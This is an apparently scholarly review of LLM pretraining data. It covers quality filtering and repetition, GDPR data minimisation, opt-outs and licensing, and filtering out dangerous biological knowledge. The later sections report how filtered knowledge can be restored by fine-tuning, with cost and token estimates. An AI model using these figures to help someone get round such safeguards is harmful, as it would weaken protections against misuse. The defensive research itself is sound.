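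One reason to loosen a filter is that a strict one leaves too little text. The top 10% of the pool in the BETR study came to 630 billion tokens, but large commercial models train on 15 trillion or more. To reach 15 trillion, a developer would have to repeat the selection about 24 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard finding on repetition, from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). Up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as fresh text, further passes bring useful gains until around the sixteenth, and the gains end at about forty.

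A formula from the same line of work describes these diminishing returns. If a dataset has *U* tokens and the model reads it *r* times, it is worth as much as the following amount of fresh text:

*U* × [1 + *R*(1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*R*))]

Researchers estimate *R* from experiments. If *R* were 15, four passes over a dataset would be worth 3.7 datasets of fresh text, and no number of passes would be worth more than 16 datasets.

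Poor quality can be treated as a reduction in the amount of text. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) proposes that loss equals *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D*^β *Q*^γ) + *E*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens and *Q* is their quality on a scale up to 1. Researchers estimate the other values. Lowering *Q* raises the loss, as lowering *D* does.

Together, the two ideas explain why the better dataset can change. Suppose a filter keeps 13 of every 100 tokens, and an average token in the whole pool is worth a fifth as much as one that passes the filter. With *R* at 15, the values are as follows.

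| Tokens of training for every 100 in the pool | Value of the filtered set | Value of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 83 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 207 | 155 |
| 2,000 | 208 | 235 |

The filtered set starts far ahead and falls behind only after many repeats, when further passes over it add almost nothing. The exact numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the possibility that too much repetition makes a model worse.

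Sedova and colleagues observed this reversal in real training runs that combined a small, high-scoring selection of web text with a larger supply of general text. After about 5 billion training tokens, the best selection changed from the top 5% of documents to the top 10%. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, which had been repeated too often.

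The larger models in the BETR study did better with lighter filtering even though no model saw the same text twice, so running out of text can't be the whole explanation. Larger models seem able to learn from text that smaller ones cannot use.

### Training on the whole pool

Mohri and colleagues took this idea to its limit by looking for the lowest loss that any combination of model size and training time could reach on each dataset. Given enough compute, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. They used random samples of Common Crawl with 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

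On the smallest sample, they compared the full text with five filtered versions.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Pages without heavy repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages with enough common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

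The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the full pool than on any of the first four filtered versions, and more training showed no sign of changing that. Models with 330 million parameters or more also did worse on the pool at first, but after enough training they did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached this point earlier.

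The researchers measured loss on three collections of clean text, including C4 and FineWeb-Edu. These are much closer to filtered data than to a raw crawl, so the choice of test did not favour the pool. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 14 million tokens is very little text for a large model. To check whether this explained the result, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. Training on the pool still produced a better model with enough compute.

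The amount of training needed for the pool to overtake RefinedWeb grew quickly with the pool's size. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion, so the total tokens read rose from under 1 billion to about 100 billion. With a model of 80 million parameters, the pool overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but never on the largest. A developer with a bigger pool therefore needs a bigger model as well as more training.

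Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the pool. In one test, they invented 10,000 "words" from random letters and filled documents with them. In another, they shuffled the order of the words in extra web pages and added up to eight times as much shuffled text as real text.

Both kinds of junk hurt small models. Random strings did less harm to larger models, and a small amount of them helped slightly. A model of 330 million parameters eventually did better with shuffled pages than without them, except with the largest amount, where training stopped before it had caught up. This is probably because shuffled pages still show which words occur together. A model trained on pages that contain both "France" and "Paris" can learn that the two are connected, even if the sentences make no sense.

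The researchers project that the whole of DCLM-Pool would produce a better model than its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. They calculated this figure in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool, and got similar answers. The projected run would need about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs so far, which they estimate at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs based on xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, a tenth of the requirement.

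By the standard approximation for compute, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOPs on four passes over the pool, or 960 trillion tokens, would have roughly 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, it would have about 17 trillion parameters but would need about 40 passes over the pool. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition stops helping at around that point.

### Why a large model can tolerate junk

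Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of what might be happening. It centres on rank, which here means the number of separate patterns a model has room for. Each kind of text has its own pattern, whose strength depends on how common and pronounced it is. A model with limited room learns the strongest patterns first, and its remaining error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns it leaves out.

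Suppose the data contains useful explanations with a strength of 2 and spam with a strength of 3. A model with room for one pattern learns the spam, and its error is 2² = 4, all of it on the useful text. If a developer filters out the spam, the same model learns the explanations and makes no avoidable error on them. A model with room for two patterns learns both, so filtering doesn't reduce its error on the explanations.

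The argument only works if the model can always tell from the input what kind of text it is reading. This is realistic for random letters or advertising, which look different from a good explanation, but not for a false statement written in the same style as a true one. If enough pages give Copenhagen as the capital of France, a larger model can't learn them separately from the correct ones, because both answer the same question.

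In a second simplified model, the researchers treat an answer as a vote among relevant training examples. If eight pages give the right answer and two give a wrong one, the right answer gets 80% of the vote. A filter that keeps four of the correct pages and none of the wrong ones raises this to 100%, while one that keeps two correct pages and one wrong one lowers it to 67%. A filter therefore helps in this model only if it removes a larger share of the wrong pages than of the correct ones, which a filter based on style may not do.

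Mohri and colleagues looked briefly at how often Common Crawl contradicts known facts. They searched for pages related to MMLU questions and asked a language model to classify them. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. Supporting pages were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones in the subjects they list. But the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, and the balance may be worse on topics where false claims are popular, such as diets or vaccines.

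### How far the result reaches

The experiments give good evidence that large models can benefit from text that common filters remove. They give much weaker evidence for the 10³⁰ figure, because the largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than DCLM-Pool and the projection compares the pool only with RefinedWeb. Somebody may also design a better filter. Mohri and colleagues tested five of the many possible filters, and a filter that removed only false statements and exact copies might keep its advantage at any scale.

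Duplicate pages are a particular problem for the extrapolation. A small random sample of the web contains few of them, but CuraWeb's makers found a great many in the full archive, so one pass over the full pool would repeat some pages many times. Mohri and colleagues doubt that this would change their general conclusion, but they did not test it.

The design of the model could matter too. All their models were dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that repetition harms these models more. Small dense models could be trained on the same data up to eight times with little damage. Repetition began to harm comparable mixture-of-experts models at four passes, and after 32 they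 did worse than the dense ones, although they do better when all the text is new. Stronger safeguards against overfitting (learning the training text too closely) reduced the damage, but none worked as well as fresh text.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a pool that needs ten passes to overtake a filtered dataset may never do so. But for the same amount of training, the filtered dataset is repeated even more, so repetition should hurt it more. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over raw text from DCLM-Pool produced a better model than 32 passes over the filtered text in DCLM-Baseline. When both were repeated equally, the filtered text produced the better model. They expect a filter between these extremes to do better than either.

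Research on repetition supports a moderate filter more clearly than it supports no filter. Sedova and colleagues found that developers could repeat a small specialist dataset 15 to 20 times if they mixed it with plenty of fresh general text, much more than the usual advice of four. The best number of repeats also depends on model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) found that a 520-million-parameter model learned a mathematical and scientific dataset better from eight passes than from sixteen. A developer who tests a filter on small models may therefore choose one that is too strict for the final model.

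Strict filtering can still be the better choice for smaller developers. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models trained efficiently on repeated passes over carefully selected text. The paper says it is unclear whether this would hold at the scale of large companies. German also has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, compared with trillions in English, so developers of German models would run out of good text sooner.

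Mohri and colleagues did no post-training, so their experiments don't show whether the full pool would keep its advantage after that stage. They also treated all the data equally throughout pretraining, while many developers save their best text for the end.

Loss and benchmark scores are also poor measures of safety. Mohri and colleagues did not measure how much personal information their models memorised, how easily an attacker could have planted text in the pool, or how the unfiltered text affected the models' values. Loss is averaged over so much text that it would hardly change if a model had memorised one person's phone number or learned a false claim from a few planted pages.

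## How can anyone show that a given piece of data is necessary?

The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, but it doesn't explain how to measure necessity. Machine learning researchers usually define the purpose as a model's performance on some task, and count data as necessary if the model does noticeably worse without them. Someone then has to choose how to measure performance and how large a drop counts as noticeable. Nearly all the formal definitions so far concern tables of personal records or recommendation systems, where it is clear what counts as one piece of data.

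### The smallest dataset that still works

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, treat minimisation as an optimisation problem. Suppose a bank has a table with a row for each customer and a column for each attribute, such as age or income. It wants to predict how customers will respond to a marketing call. For every entry in the table, it must decide whether to keep the entry or hide it. The problem is to

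minimise ‖*B*‖₁ subject to *J*(θ_min) − *J*(θ_full) ≤ α

where θ_min = arg min over θ of (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ ⊙ *B*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

*B* is a grid, the same shape as the table, that marks each entry as kept or hidden, and ‖*B*‖₁ is the number of kept entries. *J* is a model's average error on the full table. The second line describes ordinary training on the kept entries, where *n* is the number of customers, *x*ᵢ is one customer's row, and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer. The symbol ⊙ hides the entries marked hidden in *B*, and ℓ measures how wrong model *f*'s prediction is. The model θ_full is trained on everything, and α is the largest increase in error the bank will accept.

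Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real dataset. Even a table of ten customers and five columns has 2⁵⁰ possible grids, about a quadrillion, and testing each one means training a model. Ganesh and colleagues therefore used approximate methods. The one that worked best on the bank data starts with random grids, alters and combines them, trains a model on each, and keeps the best for the next round.

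This reduced the bank's table to 18.75% of its entries when a 2% drop in accuracy was allowed, and to 6.25% when a 5% drop was allowed. Most of the data were unnecessary in both cases, but allowing the larger drop also made two thirds of the entries kept at the 2% limit unnecessary.

The researchers then ran the method five times with different random choices, keeping a quarter of the entries each time. No two of the datasets overlapped by more than 25.51%, which may be little more than chance would produce. The bank needs some of its data, but it can't show that the model needs a particular customer's income, and the legal question is usually about that particular customer.

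The bank also needs the full table to find out which entries were unnecessary, so the method can reduce the data the bank stores and trains on, but not the data it collects.

### Stopping when the curve flattens

Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, try to limit collection itself. Their method gathers data in small batches. After each batch, it trains the model on portions of different sizes and fits a learning curve, which relates performance to the amount of data. Collection stops when

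dσ/d*n* ≤ *t*

where σ is performance, *n* is the number of items collected and *t* is a threshold. In other words, it stops when one more item would improve the model by less than *t*.

The researchers fit separate curves to three stages: an early one with too little data for the model to learn much, a middle one with steady gains, and a late one in which more data hardly helps. A single power law fitted to all three stages tends to predict late gains that don't occur, so relying on it leads to collecting too much data.

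They tested this on ratings of films and businesses. In one test, software requested the business ratings it was least sure about. The right stopping point, calculated from all the data, was 22% of the available ratings at one threshold and 75% at a threshold one fifth as large. The new method stopped at 26% and 70%, while a method using a single power law stopped at 31% and 100%.

Requesting ratings in this way also took much of the data from a small group of users, so collecting less in total can mean collecting more from some people. Shanmugam and colleagues add that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data, then truthfully report that the model's learning curve has not flattened.

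### Less detail about each person

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023) argue in *From Principle to Practice* that collecting fewer records does nothing for the people whose records remain. They propose keeping the same number of records with less detail in each. They cite the case of a tax agency that was fined €2.75 million for using the citizenship of childcare benefit applicants to detect fraud, when knowing whether they were residents would have worked just as well.

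One experiment used US census data to predict whether people had jobs. An algorithm merged the 196 possible values of the 16 attributes into 34 broader categories, one of which covered everyone aged 20 to 63. This raised the model's error rate by only one percentage point. Ten attributes, including race and ancestry, could be left out altogether. An attacker who tried to guess the original values was wrong 23% of the time, compared with 27.5% for someone who always guessed the most common value.

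This approach largely avoids the bank's problem of having to collect everything first. In a test on the same census data, a fully detailed sample of 3% of the records was enough to choose good categories. An organisation could then ask everyone else only for the broad categories.

The later survey by Staab and colleagues connects such methods to the legal terms. It interprets necessity as the smallest set of attributes or examples that achieves acceptable performance, and proportionality as the requirement that any further data bring a meaningful gain. On that reading, the tolerance α sets the standard for necessity, and the threshold *t* sets the standard for proportionality. Neither the survey nor the GDPR proposes a value for α or *t*.

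### A worked example from 2022

The best-known learning curve for language models shows how much depends on that value. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the curve to the results of more than 400 training runs in the 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model. The part of the loss that depends on data is 410.7 × *D*^−0.28, where *D* is the number of training tokens.

These constants are now outdated. The runs behind them used at most 500 billion tokens, so applying them to trillions of tokens is extrapolation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, also found that the equation fitted the original results poorly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Their corrected term is 2085.43 × *D*^−0.3658.

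With the 2022 constants, doubling the training data from 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.032, and doubling it from 10 trillion to 20 trillion lowers it by about 0.017. The corrected figures are 0.019 and 0.008. The second doubling lowers the loss by roughly half as much as the first but requires ten times as much extra text.

Suppose a regulator decided that doubling a dataset is justified only if it lowers the loss by a set amount. The table shows the dataset size at which doubling would no longer be justified.

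| Required drop in loss | Limit with the 2022 constants | Limit with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.2 trillion tokens | 0.3 trillion tokens |
| 0.02 | 5.1 trillion tokens | 0.9 trillion tokens |
| 0.01 | 61 trillion tokens | 5.8 trillion tokens |

Halving the requirement from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies the "necessary" data by twelve with the old constants and by nearly seven with the new ones. Neither curve ever becomes flat, so someone has to decide how much gain would justify collecting more data. A more accurate curve only improves the estimate of the gain, though the table shows that this matters a great deal.

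The value of such a gain is also hard to judge. A drop of 0.01 in loss means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1% more probability, such as 10.1% instead of 10%. Users might not notice this, or it might allow the model to succeed at a few difficult tasks that it would otherwise fail.

### Are minimised data more private?

Ganesh and colleagues tested whether their smaller datasets would protect people if someone stole the data. In a re-identification attack, the attacker already has a person's full record from another source and ranks the stolen records by how well they match it. The risk score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct record, so a score of 1 means the correct record always came first.

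On a dataset of handwritten digits, the score stayed close to 1 for most methods even when only about 20% of the data remained. A few of each image's many pixels are enough to tell it apart from the others. Reconstruction attacks, which fill in hidden entries using statistics from public data, remained a significant risk even for the smallest datasets.

Minimisation protected people less than expected because the algorithms kept entries for their value to the model, and those entries can also identify someone. Deleting whole records at random reduced re-identification more predictably, since nobody can match a deleted record to a person. Ganesh and colleagues also changed the algorithms to favour hiding columns with many distinct values, such as phone numbers. This cut the re-identification risk on the digits data by more than half at the same accuracy. It also helped on the bank data, but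 not on a set of employment records.

These attacks assume a well-informed attacker, and images of digits are a poor stand-in for personal files. Still, the results are good evidence that the size of a dataset is an unreliable measure of privacy. *Only What's Necessary* (Aslam, Ray and colleagues, 2026) measures privacy separately for surveillance video. One model looks for unusual events in blurred or thinned-out footage, while another tries to infer private attributes such as gender and skin tone. An operator can then choose the most useful footage that stays within a limit on what the second model may infer, but somebody has to set that limit, as with any other threshold.

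Data can also leak when it is used to select other data. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studied the practice of using a private dataset only to choose public examples, then training on the public ones. In one common method, each public image gets a score equal to its similarity to the closest private image. An attacker who has the public images and a list of possible private ones can work out which private image would have produced each score. The list of selected images also leaked information, and so did the final model if the attacker had planted a few specially made images in the public pool.

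BETR, the ranking method described earlier, also scores pages by their closeness to individual examples, but those examples are public benchmark questions. A developer who used customers' conversations instead might expose those conversations. Methods that average over all the private examples leaked less information, unless the private set was small. Adding noise to the selection, a form of differential privacy, reduced the leaks.

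Selection can create risks for the chosen documents as well. *CoLA* (2026) describes an attack that strengthens membership inference by using information about which examples a developer selected.

### Why text is harder

Measuring necessity is harder for a web crawl, because each document contributes so little. Suppose the gardener's post is 200 tokens long and a developer adds it to 10 trillion other tokens. By the 2022 curve, the loss would fall by about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The loss would vary far more between two training runs that differ only in their random starting values, so no experiment could detect the effect.

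If a regulator applied the test to each document separately, every document would fail, and a developer who removed them all would have nothing left to train on. Yet together, 50 billion posts of that length make up the 10 trillion tokens that lower the loss by 0.017 in the example above.

Testing larger groups of documents makes the effects measurable, but the result depends on what else is in the dataset. If two gardening forums contain much the same advice, a developer could drop either one without harm but would still need the other. Each forum would therefore fail the test while the other is present.

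The amount of data that is necessary also depends on compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected equation suggests that compute is used most efficiently at about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one trained with 10²⁶ needs about 18 trillion. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on far more, about 170 tokens per parameter. A developer may choose to train a smaller model on more text because a smaller model is cheaper to run. So a decision about running costs can increase the amount of text that seems necessary. Better text may reduce that amount. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data.

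The GDPR doesn't let a developer collect as much personal data as possible on the grounds that text useless to today's model may be useful to a larger one, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains. A developer could more defensibly justify the data for a particular planned model, stating the model's size, its compute budget and the smallest gain that counts. A regulator could check the calculation, though the developer would still have chosen most of the numbers.

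### Personal details instead of whole documents

One reply is that data minimisation applies to personal data, so the developer needs to justify the personal details in a document, not the document itself. A gardener's advice may be useful to a model whether or not her name appears below it. The question is then whether models need the names of private individuals, which is much easier to test.

A developer could train two small models on the same text, one with real names and one with invented ones, and compare them on the tasks the final model is meant to do. A single comparison would cover the names in billions of documents. Average loss would be a poor measure because memorising names lowers it, and the developer should be trying to avoid that memorisation. For example, a model that has memorised a person's name is better at predicting the signature on their post.

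*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for the least revealing version of a user's message to a chatbot that still gets a useful answer. The algorithm could remove more personal detail when the model answering was more powerful. This result is about messages to finished models, so it doesn't show that larger models can also learn from less personal detail in pretraining.

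The reply is strongest for names, email addresses and telephone numbers of private people. It is weaker for public figures, since answering questions about politics requires knowing who holds office. People can also be identifiable without a name. A post about "my husband, the only vet in the village" might identify him to any neighbour. A developer could make such details vaguer, as Staab and colleagues did with ages, but in ordinary prose somebody has to find them first, and according to the survey they are subtle and vary with context.

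Removing personal details doesn't reduce the number of pages a developer gathers, because software can't find the names in a page until a crawler has fetched it. If the developer then deletes the unredacted copy, the archive and the training set both contain less personal data.

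## What does a model lose when whole kinds of text are left out?

When developers remove names from a page, a model can still learn from the rest. Some developers go further and leave out whole websites because the owners object, or whole subjects because the knowledge is dangerous. Quality filters select pages by style, whereas these omissions depend on a text's owner or subject.

Experiments on both kinds of omission suggest that a model loses little if the remaining text covers the same material, and a lot otherwise. Leaving out a particular newspaper therefore does little harm, because its stories also appear on other sites, but it is hard to keep a model from learning about a subject without removing nearly everything written about it.

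Like the research on quality filters, most of these experiments are about what to train on, not what to collect.

### Openly licensed text

The strictest rule about permission is to use only text that anyone may use. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents and old books. Some of it is in the public domain, and the rest carries a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The researchers therefore left out works whose licences forbid commercial use.

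Licences on the web are unreliable. A page may carry a Creative Commons notice that covers only one photograph, or somebody may have attached an open licence to a work they don't own. To build the web portion, the researchers searched 52 Common Crawl archives for licence notices, then manually checked the 1,000 sites that supplied the most text and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

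They then trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. FineWeb, which is not filtered by licence, gave the best results on most tests. The filtered version of the Common Pile came first on MMLU and the ARC science questions, but did significantly worse than FineWeb on three tests of everyday reasoning, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an ordinary situation. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little text of this kind, of which the gardener's post on tomato blight is an example.

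The researchers also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. They trained the first on 1 trillion tokens, and it beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half the tests. It was especially good at writing code. They trained the second on 2 trillion tokens, and it performed about as well as Llama 2, although they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total.

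Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens of unrestricted text, did better than either on most tests. Its training set was so much larger that the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from licensing. But matching Qwen3's training run with open text alone would require far more than the Common Pile contains.

An open licence covers copyright but not data protection. The Common Pile includes discussions from StackExchange and GitHub, where people post under their own names. Its makers replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but not names.

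### Websites that opt out

A milder rule is to use public web pages unless the site's robots.txt file blocks AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses under this rule. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version, original and filtered.

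On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the model trained without opted-out text averaged 42.8. The second model's lead comes from one test, and on the other nine the first model was ahead by about 0.3 points. Differences this small are probably noise.

The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This cut another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6. Even questions about political claims and recent changes to facts showed no drop. Fan and colleagues think that other pages supplied the same facts, often by republishing the articles. In the full dataset, 0.35% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article. After the researchers removed sites that had opted out, including the newspaper's own, 0.27% still did, so opting out gives a publisher only partial protection.

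Specialist knowledge suffered more. The model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead it. The clearest loss was in medicine, where several large publishers block crawlers. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allow crawling, and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and a score for health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back news, or mathematics and science, made no consistent difference.

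In the same test on a model trained on only 90 billion tokens, the medical sites hardly helped. If the loss from leaving them out appears only in well-trained models, it could be larger in commercial models, which train for much longer.

Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, applies the opt-out rule at a larger scale. Its developers checked which sites now block AI crawlers and removed those sites from every crawl back to 2013 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). This goes further than Common Crawl, which follows the robots.txt file in force on the day of the crawl. English lost a larger share of its tokens than other languages did.

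The second version of the models is also trained on images. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that excluding sites that object would remove about 2% of MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images, while keeping only the sites that appear in an existing database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. Most of the difference comes from sites that are missing from the database, not from sites that refused. But the EDPB says that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent, so a developer can't assume that all those sites are willing.

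A retroactive rule also requires records of where content came from. The Apertus developers could not apply opt-outs to image collections that store only the address of a hosting service, because they could not tell who owned the content. Keeping each document's original address takes slightly more storage but allows developers to honour later objections.

### Removing a dangerous subject

Some text is lawful to use but contains information that developers would rather a model didn't learn, such as how to make a biological weapon. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can block dangerous questions, but it can't control what people do with a downloaded copy.

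In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep such knowledge out from the start. Their filter first checks each document for technical terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology that people could misuse. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. A classifier then checks the rest and rejects those that seem to be about dangerous biology. Together, the two stages used less than 1% as much compute as training. A stricter version drops the classifier and rejects every document with two or more blocklist terms, which is 8.4% of documents.

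The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what an attacker would need. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second version in which the model judges each answer separately. On the second version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably decline.

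Anthropic found a smaller effect when Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and natural science did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about more capable models.

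Chen and colleagues wanted both training sets to be the same size, so they drew the filtered one from a larger pool. In that design, a developer who filters out dangerous text has to collect more text overall.

### Hiding words instead of documents

Dangerous or unwanted facts often appear in documents that are mostly about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of an article about growing vegetables in water that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, whereas Rathi and Radford's filter hides only the words about disease.

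The researchers tried two ways of excluding unwanted medical words from training. In the first, the words stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. The second also replaces the words in the input with a special marker. To find the words, the researchers labelled a sample of text using another language model's internal responses to medical topics, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier uses the context on both sides of each word, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to computer security.

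Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and biology as a closely related subject that the models should keep. For the same loss of medical ability, hiding words reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did. The largest model trained with the marker was only as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth.

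A developer may still want a model to recognise a forbidden subject and decline to discuss it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with the marker refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

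The same approach might work for personal data such as the gardener's signature, but Rathi and Radford did not test this, and names are a different problem from medical vocabulary.

### Putting the knowledge back

Someone who downloads a filtered model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of chosen text. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid that suppression, but it did not undo the effect of filtering.

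This protection is modest in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for such an attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text is the bigger obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker avoids that obstacle if somebody has already assembled the text.

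Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict the sequence of building blocks in a protein, much as a language model predicts words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and then tried to restore what the models had lost. This cost $47 to $79 in computing for their largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, and less for smaller models.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make recovery harder by adding a second step to filtering. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they took one step that adjusted the model to predict some of the removed documents *worse*. The table compares this with other methods for a model of about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model was at predicting correct answers than a model trained on everything.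 The last column shows how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to train on to match the unfiltered model at predicting such articles.

| Method | Rise in loss on medical answers | Rise in loss on biology answers | Fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Hiding tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then suppressing the subject after pretraining | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
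| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression during pretraining multiplied the effort needed for recovery by 20. The same method had only tripled that effort for a model with 113 million parameters, so the benefit grew with model size. However, the method works only if the developer keeps the unwanted documents and trains on them. A developer who had deleted them for legal reasons, or never collected them, would have to rely on filtering alone.

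In the first row, 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, were enough to undo the filter, while O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood hundreds of millions. The two results differ in subject, models and definition of recovery. A model can quickly learn the style and vocabulary of medical articles, which makes it better at predicting them, without learning the facts it would need to pass an exam. Any claim about how long a filter lasts therefore depends on how recovery is measured.

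### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Knowledge that helps someone make a weapon often helps someone else make a vaccine, so filtering out dangerous text also removes some useful text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to discard too much rather than too little, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this removed many harmless documents. Chen and colleagues found that natural science was most affected when they made their filter stricter.

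In Glarou and Jaggi's figures, removing documents hurt biology about a third as much as medicine. Hiding tokens hurt both subjects more but in about the same proportion, so at this size the finer filter did not separate the two any better. Suppression during pretraining separated them most clearly, with biology losing about a seventh as much as medicine. General knowledge hardly changed with any method.

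Biologists label proteins by the organism they come from, so a filter can identify viral proteins far more accurately than it can identify a topic in ordinary prose. Filtering out viral proteins barely changed how well the protein models predicted other proteins, at every model size, but it made them worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, a skill that is useful to people who study disease.

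Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to keep this knowledge for those who need it. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The developer can switch the module off for the public and leave it on for approved researchers.

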